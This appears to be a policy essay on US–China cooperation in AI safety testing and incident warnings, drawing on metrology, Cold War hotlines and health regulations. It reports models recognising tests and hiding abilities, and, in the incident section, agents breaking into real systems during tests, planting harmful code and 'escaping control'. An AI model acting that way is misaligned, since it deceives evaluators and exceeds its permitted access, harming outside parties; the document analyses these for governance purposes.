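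Some people on each side also think AI safety is the other's trick. Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese state-backed media described similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead. Officials who propose a joint test have to expect this accusation at home.

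### Should the two governments talk about testing at all?

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a modest exchange in which specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to share how they assess and reduce a few risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would act for its own reasons rather than as part of a bargain, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". The exchange would not need inspections, since neither government would be relying on the other to keep a promise.

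They say that the two countries should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms". That may be good advice for the opening meetings, but norms can form without being the aim. If both governments tested their most capable models before release, told each other how they did it, and kept doing so for several years, officials would come to expect it, and that expectation would be a norm.

The two writers may also have been too cautious. In July they judged Triolo's idea of a "crisis management mechanism" too ambitious for the next phase of the talks. Ten weeks later the two presidents agreed to set up the incident channel, which is part of such a mechanism, but did not adopt the rest of Triolo's proposal, which included red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and other dangers.

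Some Chinese experts want much the same exchange. In Concordia AI's newsletter, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges on evaluation, a dialogue on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also lists evaluation methods and incident reporting, but she insists on reciprocity and writes that China would not accept a place in risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US". By that standard, Chinese testers would need a say in the methods, and they had none when the American-backed network of institutes wrote its guidance.

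McGuire thinks the talks should aim for more ambitious agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. Such agreements would need verification, and each side would have a reason to cheat, so starting with limits could delay the simpler technical work.

One argument against engagement is that American testers, if they know more than their Chinese counterparts, have more to give away. Bessent himself argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Sceptics can add that China has withheld data under earlier science agreements, and that a dialogue lets both governments look responsible while they race to develop AI. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), which covers the Beijing summit as a whole, found few major new deals and no change in the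 underlying competition.

These are good reasons to limit an exchange, but weaker reasons to refuse one. The risk of helping a rival is greatest for prompts and tools that draw out dangerous abilities, and small for definitions, reporting formats and published testing methods. McGuire believes that even tighter export controls would not rule out cooperation with China on AI safety. The American specialists in this debate mostly disagree about how much to expect from the talks, not about whether to hold them.

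The danger that one side will use the AI talks as leverage has grown since 2024, because the same two officials now negotiate both tariffs and AI. Beijing could ask for chip licences in return for an exchange on testing, or either side could suspend the exchange during a trade dispute. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and its future may depend on the next meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce ends, the AI dialogue could stop too.

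## Could rival states align their evaluation methods without giving away secrets?

Two testing bodies can't compare results unless they tell each other something about how they test. Much of that information is harmless, but some could help the other country build stronger models or break into networks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) is the fullest attempt to separate the harmless information from the risky. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and staff of the Safe AI Forum, which supports the IDAIS meetings. None of them works at a Chinese institution, so the study mostly reflects Western researchers' fears about cooperation.

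Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint work. Could it advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities? Could it help the rival more than one's own side? Could it expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's networks? And could a partner use the contact to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software? Their ratings for four areas of work are:

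| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

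Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. They carry little risk because they mostly record what participants already know, although states and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own technology.

Verification means checking a claim someone has made, for example about how much computing power a training run used. The checker only has to learn whether the claim is true. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft observe their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival who helped build the checking tool could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat later. Developing the tool in public, with rewards for finding flaws, would reduce that danger.

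Evaluations are harder to share because a good method for testing a model can also improve it. Researchers found, for example, that models solved many problems better when told to "think step by step". Testers use this technique to find out what a model can do, and some developers have built it into their products. Tests for cyber and biological dangers also draw on specialist knowledge that governments protect. If states share infrastructure, meaning software and computers, a partner could tamper with it or use it for something else.

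No area scores worse than "moderate", and Bucknall and colleagues don't recommend avoiding the harder ones. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so their ranking shows only where it is safest to start.

### Does the ranking still hold in late 2026?

Protocols are still the easiest to align. Verification looks less promising than it did, because little of the research is ready to use, even if it may be safe to share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that if existing AI hardware has flaws that nobody can repair, even simple guarantees about a test could take several years. Verification also depends on chips that both sides trust, and Washington and Beijing argue about chips more than anything else.

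Some evaluations have become more sensitive since the study. When designers plant the weaknesses in a simulated network, a rival learns little from a record of the attack beyond what those weaknesses were. But on UK AISI's Zero Energy range, the models had to do original security research to get in, so a full record of those runs could serve as a guide to new attacks.

Other evaluations have become easier to share because Chinese companies now publish models strong enough to be worth testing for dangerous abilities. An American and a Chinese institute can each test the same model without giving the other access to anything. A single rating for "evaluations" covers both cases, so it is too broad to guide officials. They would do better to consider separately each thing that testers might exchange.

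### What a rival could learn from each exchange

The list below runs roughly from the least sensitive item to the most.

| Item | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Which dangers the other government takes seriously |
| Blank reporting templates | Which test conditions the other side records |
| Methods | How the other side draws out a model's abilities |
| Harmless practice tasks | The style and difficulty of its tests |
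| Results | How strong a model is and where it fails |
| Dangerous test items | Which steps in an attack or a weapon are hardest, and perhaps how to do them |
| Model access | Some of the model's abilities from its answers, or the whole model from its weights |

States could share definitions and blank templates while giving away almost nothing. A template could have fields for the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools, how crashed runs were handled, and whether safeguards were on. If two institutes filled in the same template for a published model, they could explain many differences between their scores without discussing anything secret.

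Some evaluation methods are much riskier to share than others. A rule for counting crashed runs is harmless, but an unpublished set of prompts that doubles a model's success at hacking is more sensitive than any practice task. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls technical discussion of tests for dangerous abilities "delicate but doable". He suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure either figure that precisely, so this comparison mainly helps with clear cases. Where the details are too risky to share, Sheehan suggests that officials discuss their broader approach to testing instead.

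Sharing a safety method with an enemy has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Practice tasks imitate the form of a dangerous test without its content. A cyber task could use a flaw that software companies fixed years ago, and a chemistry task could ask for a plan to make an ordinary dye instead of a nerve agent. Testers would still have to choose budgets, tools and scoring methods, so two institutes can use these tasks to check whether they work in the same way, but not to establish that a model is safe.

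Test scores for a published model reveal little that a rival could not find out itself, but scores for an unreleased model show how far ahead its developer is. Results can also expose weaknesses. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that states have strategic reasons to hide how they evaluate the AI they use in diplomacy and intelligence, because a counterpart could exploit the flaws. It also warns that ministries and allies that buy from the same supplier could share those flaws.

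Test questions about dangerous abilities are risky to share even without their answers. A good set of questions about making a pathogen shows which steps stop most people, and the marking guide may explain how to get past them. Bucknall and colleagues add that someone trying to build a model with a dangerous ability could use the test to measure progress.

A rival with access to a model's answers can train its own model on them, as in the dispute over distillation. If it has the weights, it can copy the model, remove its safeguards and study it indefinitely. The developer can't take the weights back. Khawam (2026) makes this point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* about models whose weights are already public.

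### Tests that stop working once people know them

Some test material is worth keeping secret even from allies, because developers can tune a model to questions they know. This raises the score without necessarily improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. Bucknall and colleagues see a possible benefit, since developers who compete for high scores on a safety test may make their models safer. But that only works if the test is hard for an unsafe model to pass.

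Advanced models can also sometimes recognise a test, and may then behave more honestly than they would with an ordinary user, or hide an ability they would use elsewhere. Exchanging tasks could make this worse, because models trained on the tasks would learn what tests look like. If one institute's test looked more artificial than another's, the same model might behave differently in each, and comparing the scores would not show why. Testers could record how often a model mentioned that it might be in a test, although a model can suspect this without writing it down.

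A sensible approach is for the institutes to share practice tasks for comparing their work and keep private tasks for judging new models. The exam-scoring method that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro could connect the two sets. If each institute ran several published models on both sets, the shared tasks would put the private ones on a common scale of difficulty, without either institute having to show the other its private tasks.

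Each institute could also publish a digital fingerprint of its private tasks before a test. The fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files, doesn't reveal their contents. When the institute later retired the tasks and released the harmless ones, the other side could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had changed them.

### How measurement laboratories compare their work

Rival states already compare measurements in other fields. Most industrial countries have a national metrology institute, which keeps the country's most accurate standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage. In 1999 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up an arrangement under which these institutes compare their results and recognise one another's certificates. The American, Chinese and Russian institutes all take part, and the American one is CAISI's parent body.

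The arrangement depends on "key comparisons". A committee of specialists chooses a quantity that tests the main techniques in a field, and the participating laboratories measure the same object or matching samples. Each laboratory uses its own instruments and doesn't have to reveal how it built them. It reports a value with its uncertainty, the range within which the true value probably lies. The organisers use the results to calculate a reference value, then publish how far each laboratory's result is from it.

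CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) divides mutual recognition into two parts. In the first, institutes recognise how closely their standards agree, which corresponds to the third of the five levels of agreement, comparable results. In the second, they accept each other's certificates, which corresponds to the fourth level. An institute can join the first part without the second. Washington and Beijing could likewise compare AI test scores without promising to rely on them.

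The legal terms would also suit rivals. The institutes' directors sign with their governments' approval, but the arrangement is not a treaty and creates no binding obligations. It covers the institutes but not necessarily their countries' regulators. An institute can leave with six months' notice. When the arrangement began, the institutes used earlier comparisons, going back to about 1988, as provisional results instead of waiting for a full round.

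The arrangement grew large despite these modest terms. *Recommendations from the Working Group* (Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review, 2016) counted almost 1,400 comparisons, and 258 institutes now take part, according to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (BIPM, 2021). Trade was one reason for this growth. A resolution of the CGPM (1999), the conference of states that oversees the system, cited the growing need to show that trade-related measurements and test results were equivalent. AI testing has no comparable commercial pressure yet, though companies that sell models in several countries might welcome having fewer different tests to satisfy.

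### A worked comparison of two AI tests

Laboratories often check whether two results agree by calculating the normalised error, E:

E = (x₁ − x₂) ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their uncertainties, usually at a confidence level of about 95%. If E lies between −1 and 1, the stated uncertainties can explain the difference. Otherwise, at least one laboratory has probably missed a source of error.

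Suppose an American and a Chinese institute download the same open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public. Each gives it 200 independent attempts at the same practice task. All the figures in this example are invented. The model succeeds in 60% of the American attempts and 46% of the Chinese ones. For a success rate p over n attempts, the uncertainty due to luck is about:

U = 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

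That gives 6.93 percentage points for the American result and 7.05 for the Chinese one. The normalised error is therefore:

E = (60 − 46) ÷ √(6.93² + 7.05²) = 14 ÷ 9.89 = 1.42

The results differ by more than luck can easily explain, so the institutes compare their reporting templates and find that the Americans allowed ten million tokens per attempt, while the Chinese allowed only two million. The Chinese institute repeats the test with ten million, and the model now succeeds in 55% of attempts. E falls to 0.51, so the results now agree within their uncertainties. The institutes have learned, without revealing a dangerous task or an unreleased model, that the token budget probably caused most of the gap.

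A low E can simply mean that the tests were run too few times to detect a difference. Two different models succeeded in six and three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, and the formula gives E = 0.71, which counts as agreement. Two institutes could make any pair of tests agree by running each one only a few times, so they would need to set a minimum precision in advance. With success rates near 50%, each institute needs about 200 attempts to detect a gap of ten percentage points. Short tasks would therefore suit a first comparison better than a cyber range where one run takes many hours.

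The simple formula for U also accounts only for chance. Different agent software or a grader that makes mistakes would add to the uncertainty, and the institutes would have to estimate how much. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that in the international network's joint test of AI agents, automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A comparison in English and Chinese would need people fluent in both languages to check the grader.

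In the network's joint exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools themselves. Beijing probably would not accept a comparison in which Americans ran the models and Chinese staff only annotated the answers. In a key comparison, each laboratory makes its own measurements, which avoids this problem.

### What the comparison can't settle

AI testers lack the agreed units that metrologists and seismologists have. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI evaluation as a field that makes little use of metrology and whose results largely cannot be compared. The Singapore Conference on AI likewise found that methods for measuring AI risk generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision.

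Governments could also disagree about what a shared score means. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti would start from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with beginners, and work backwards to a practical test. The claim that a model that fails is probably safe assumes that the testers tried hard enough, and a rival would have reason to doubt this when the score favoured the other country's company.

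Institutes whose results match on one model may not match on the next, so they would have to keep recalibrating. But an open-weight model can serve as a fixed reference because its files don't change. An institute can retest it after updating its software to see whether the institute's own scores have shifted.

### Testing a secret model with a secret test

The hardest case is one in which a country wants to test a foreign developer's unreleased model with tasks it will not reveal. Special hardware could in principle keep both the model and the tasks secret. The developer would load its model into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, and the foreign tester would load its tasks. The hardware would certify which program was running and release only the results both sides had agreed to share. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials suggesting that such enclaves can keep test data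 private.

Those enclaves mainly protect companies that rent computers from a cloud provider. A government that owned the building would be a much stronger threat, because it could open the machine and attack the chip itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that the hardware would need significant changes before rival states could rely on it. Elicitation is another problem. Testers often study a model's failures and adjust their prompts or tools, but they couldn't do this with a sealed computer that released only a score. If they could run new code inside it, both sides would have to agree on what that code could reveal.

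A treaty could rely on trusted people in place of some of the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international technical body whose officials would test models at its own facilities or at monitored computing centres. Other countries would get access to a model only if its owner allowed it. This would protect the weights better than handing them to a rival. However, the United States and China have not agreed even to exchange a template, and this plan would require them to accept an international inspectorate.

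### Export controls and other legal limits

Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argued in China Daily that the two countries can test AI models together without shared laws. Shared laws aren't necessary, but each country's own laws could still block the exchange.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order barring foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said in response that it had taken its latest AI models offline (Associated Press, *Anthropic says has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). A worldwide licence requirement on these grounds had no precedent, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026),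 and an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada went to court to overturn it.

As worded, the order covered a tester from London as well as one from Shanghai. The department also authorised release to specific trusted partners, but it would be unlikely to do so for a Chinese institute. Published information generally falls outside American export rules, so states could still exchange definitions, templates and public methods. Sharing classified test items would need separate permission from the agency that owns them.

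China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that China would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and no final list seems to have appeared.

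Under this draft, an American institute could keep testing Chinese models online or downloading those with public weights. A Chinese company might need a licence to install an unreleased model on a foreign testing server. The rules could become stricter, because Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

In both countries, then, the law is most permissive where the security risk is lowest. A first comparison using public weights and newly written practice tasks should raise few export problems if the institutes publish the tasks, although developers could then train on them. The law is less clear for cases of intermediate risk, such as an unpublished elicitation method or a score for a model that only a few people have seen. Officials would probably need legal advice before discussing either.

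### Could a third country host the work?

A host country could collect the reports, check the calculations and give both sides somewhere to meet. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures plays a similar coordinating role in the 1999 arrangement. Singapore is a plausible host for AI because it has helped lead joint tests and has brought Chinese and American researchers together. Its Project Moonshot testing software has also been used in an international exercise.

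American chip rules have made Singapore a less convenient place to run large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names it among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold there might end up elsewhere. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to these countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion. A Singaporean laboratory could therefore rent computers from an American cloud company, but Chinese testers might not want to run their private tasks on them.

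Giving the host no models would be simpler. Each institute could test the open-weight model at home and send Singapore its completed template and scores in a sealed file. Singapore would open both files at the same time, so that neither side could adjust its result after seeing the other's. This needs very little computing power and keeps each institute's private tasks in its own country. Singapore would still have to protect the files from spies and gain the trust of both governments. Beijing might object that Singapore belongs to the international testing network that China has not joined. If so, the two institutes could ask a second host to check Singapore's work.

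## Could rival states warn one another of serious AI incidents?

A warning that an AI system has broken into another country's networks is of little use after a few days, whereas two institutes can spend months comparing test scores. Warnings also require less agreement than testing does, since governments only have to agree on which events are serious enough to report. Rival states have promised to warn one another about nuclear weapons accidents, reactor accidents and disease outbreaks, and they have kept some of those promises.

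### The hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a crucial letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his reports home through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the line that August. They chose a teletype over a telephone because written messages gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think. Operators in both capitals sent each other test messages every hour.

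US and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, exchanging about 20 messages in six days during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson told Moscow that the US aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft and, without the message, might have misread what they were doing.

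The hotline let leaders send warnings but did not require them to. An agreement of 30 September 1971 added that duty. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained event that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither had to report accidents below that threshold, even embarrassing ones. Both also promised to give notice of missile launches planned in the other's direction.

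There seems to be no public record of either side using the agreement to report an accident. On 9 November 1979, training data made American warning computers show a Soviet missile attack. Officers recognised the error within minutes, but Washington did not tell Moscow about it. After the news leaked, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to President Carter.

Routine notices of missile launches had a much better record. From 1988 they went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments had agreed to create in 1987. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices. Satellites can detect a launch anyway, so hiding one would gain little. Sending and receiving regular notices also keeps the centers' staff in practice.

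### Chernobyl and the duty to report reactor accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days. On 28 April radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant, and Swedish officials worked out that the contamination had come from the east. Soviet television announced the accident that evening.

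Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. If radiation from a civil accident may cross a border and affect another country's safety, the state responsible must notify that country "forthwith". It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then follow up with the likely cause, the expected development and the measures it has taken. Each party names a contact available around the clock. The United States and China are both parties. Reporting is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

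The weakness of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is that the state where the accident happens decides whether the release could matter to other states. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear fuel plant, but Russia denied any accident there and no state sent a notice. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even a state that knew it was responsible could have argued that it owed no notice.

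Radiation alarms in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident despite Soviet silence. Other countries could detect only some AI incidents in a similar way. A victim abroad may find traces of a break-in, but other countries might see nothing if thieves copied a model or a developer lost control of a system inside its own data centre.

### Disease reports and the 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations of 2005 give governments less room to decide for themselves. Health officials have to ask four questions about an unusual event in their country:

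- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. Governments must always report a few diseases, including SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so a state that obeys the rules may take three days in all. The WHO can also act on press reports and ask a government to confirm them.

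Influenza shows how scientific contacts can support such a rule. From 2004 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped China build up its flu surveillance, which grew to more than 400 laboratories. When the H7N9 bird flu began to infect people in 2013, China notified the WHO on 31 March, and its scientists published the virus's genetic sequences the same day. The joint work probably helped, because Chinese laboratories could identify a new virus quickly and their staff knew the foreign specialists who would want to see it. But good working relations did not guarantee openness, since China held back samples of the same virus later in the decade.

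The CDC also kept an adviser inside China's disease-control agency in Beijing, where she trained Chinese field epidemiologists to investigate outbreaks. Reuters reported in March 2020 that this adviser, Linda Quick, had left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end that September. One of her predecessors told Reuters that someone in the job could have helped governments react much faster to COVID-19. The CDC replied that it still had staff in China and that ending the post had not affected what it learned.

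It is hard to say who was right. The head of the Chinese agency, George Gao, reportedly learned of the outbreak in Wuhan only on 30 December 2019, from leaked local notices. An adviser in his building could hardly have known sooner. She would have been more useful in the following weeks, when former trainees might have told her how doubtful the official case counts were.

The WHO's office in China first learned of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission, before the Chinese government had notified it. The WHO asked Beijing for details the next day and received them on 3 January. Around the same time George Gao, the head of China's CDC, spoke by telephone to his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, whom he knew. Chinese laboratories already had the virus's genome, but it was not public until 11 January, when a scientist in Shanghai released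 it without permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification".

Scientists therefore passed on a warning within days, but those in China were not free to decide how much to disclose. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so direct contact between the two countries' specialists probably matters more now than it did in 2019.

### What is public about the AI incident channel

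*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a direct line for AI incidents, modeled on the Cold War hotline, a few weeks after the Geneva talks. Bessent proposed an American version to He Lifeng on 20 September 2026, and the two presidents agreed to a channel five days later.

The United States and China do not seem to have agreed on how an alert channel would work. On 3 October, a week after the summit, Bessent still spoke of planning to propose a notification process, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. In November he again said the two countries were setting up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In an interview after the Shenzhen summit, he listed an understanding on military AI among its main achievements,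 but AsiaOne's account of the interview does not mention the channel.

| Question | What is public in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who staffs it? | No official answer |
| What sets it off? | Washington's proposal covered national security incidents; there is no agreed definition |
| What does a notice contain? | Nothing published |
| How soon must it come? | "Swiftly", according to Bessent |
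| Must a government send one? | Nothing published |
| What must the receiver do? | Nothing published |

The wording on national security comes from Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), which adds that Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel rather than a kind of treaty. Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026) describes the channel, "by several accounts", as an open line between Bessent and He with no technical staff behind it. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, likewise calls it a concept and says the main open question is who decides whether an incident is a serious threat. China would not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

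Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks such gaps could be dangerous. According to EconoTimes's summary, Washington and Beijing have not agreed on which incidents deserve a notice or how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. This is a good reason to settle the criteria early, but a notice without agreed criteria would still be better than none. Johnson's message about the Liberty worked without an agreed definition because it explained something the Soviets could see.

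Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and Chinese governments need to be in the habit of talking before they face an AI crisis. The record of existing US–China crisis lines supports them. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recall that American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after a mid-air collision near Hainan Island. The hotline existed in both crises, but Chinese officials apparently did not want to talk before their leaders had decided what to say. The line between the two defence ministries also needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

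Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, suggests judging the warning channel as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary, unverified step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, the channel can be useful even if it is incomplete, as long as someone answers it.

### Who would know about an incident first?

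Companies own the most capable AI models and may know about an incident for weeks before any official does. In a nuclear accident, by contrast, the government usually owns the weapon or licenses the reactor. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees this difference as the main flaw in copying the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. She points out that some of this year's break-ins became known only because companies reported them, and argues that a warning channel between states is pointless unless governments also regulate developers.

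Karson and Koh agree that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel now because waiting for mature reporting rules may take too long. Their position seems stronger. A channel requires few resources, and American companies voluntarily disclosed several incidents in summer 2026, so the US government would have had information to pass on. However, a company that discloses an incident after finishing its own review is not giving an urgent warning.

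American reporting deadlines are also long. GCSP notes that California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", including stolen model weights and loss of control, and that New York's law allows about 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life. China's general cybersecurity rules give most network operators only four hours to report a fairly serious incident.

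If an American company took the full 15 days to report an incident, and the government then followed the health regulations' timetable of two days to assess the event and one to send the notice, Beijing would hear after 18 days. With the 72-hour window, it would hear after six days. UK AISI's tests showed that a capable model can compromise a hardened simulated network in less than a day.

Karson and Koh suggest the State Department as the American host, with support from CAISI, which has contacts with the developers. The department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which operates around the clock. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. They prefer civilian hosts because military contacts are usually the first to be cut when relations worsen. This arrangement looks sounder than a line between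 two finance officials, although Bessent and He would still be useful when an incident needed a political decision.

### A trial threshold for the incidents of 2026

The threshold for sending a warning has to filter out many incidents. According to Huxiu, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026 alone, or about ten a day. If a channel carried them all, people would soon stop reading it.

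Karson and Koh would limit notices to events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. That would exclude nearly everything that happened in 2026, including events that China might have wanted to know about. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, prefer triggers that pick out incidents in which countries have to work together to contain the damage. Combined with the four questions from the health regulations, this suggests a simple rule. A government would owe its counterpart a notice if an incident had reached the other country, or could soon do so, and if at least one of these were also true:

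- it had caused serious harm or plausibly could;
- the developer no longer controlled the system;
- the other government could mistake it for a deliberate attack.

Several incidents reported in summer 2026 can serve as test cases. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were attacking a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents acting on their own broke into Hugging Face, a platform where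 developers share AI models (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). OpenAI has also said that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service.

| Incident | Could it have reached China? | Notice to Beijing under the trial rule? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Yes, Chinese companies publish models there | Yes |
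| Anthropic model puts harmful code in a public software repository | Yes, anyone could have downloaded it | Yes |
| Anthropic's other cases | Only if the systems belonged to Chinese organisations or served them | Only in that case |
| Meta model enters one company | The same | Only in that case |
| Google model enters three companies | The same | Only in that case |
| OpenAI model enters the Australian service | No | No, but Australia was owed one |

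The Hugging Face case most clearly calls for notice, because the agents were acting without human direction and tampered files on the platform could have spread to users everywhere. The harmful code in the repository also qualifies, because a Chinese company that found it might have mistaken it for an American attack. In both cases the US government would have been responsible for giving notice, since the developers were American. It should have sent a preliminary notice within 24 hours of officials learning that the incident could cross the border, and a fuller account later.

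The cases involving companies depend on who the victims were, which a developer may not know at first. It would be sensible to send a short notice when in doubt and withdraw it later if necessary, as seismic and tsunami centres do. In the Australian case, a line between only two countries would not be enough, because Australia would need a separate arrangement with the United States to receive the same warning.

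Bessent has spoken of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models. That wording would miss a case he has described, in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, according to Brown. Anthropic, an American company, may well have noticed first. A better rule would require whichever government learns of an incident to report it, wherever the model comes from.

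The trial rule also misses patterns across smaller incidents. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all had models enter real systems within a few months, mostly during tests. Several of these incidents fall below the threshold individually, but together they suggest that developers often failed to seal their test environments properly. Gomez and Machado want frameworks to cover patterns of incidents as well as single events. Gomez (2026) adds that incidents can go undetected because several parties depend on one another for information. Neither government needed an emergency line to learn about this pattern, but Chinese developers run similar tests and could have checked their own tests.

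### The cargo ship

The trial rule works badly for one reported military incident from 2026. According to Huxiu's retelling of a CNN story, analysts at the US military's special operations command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during that spring's conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

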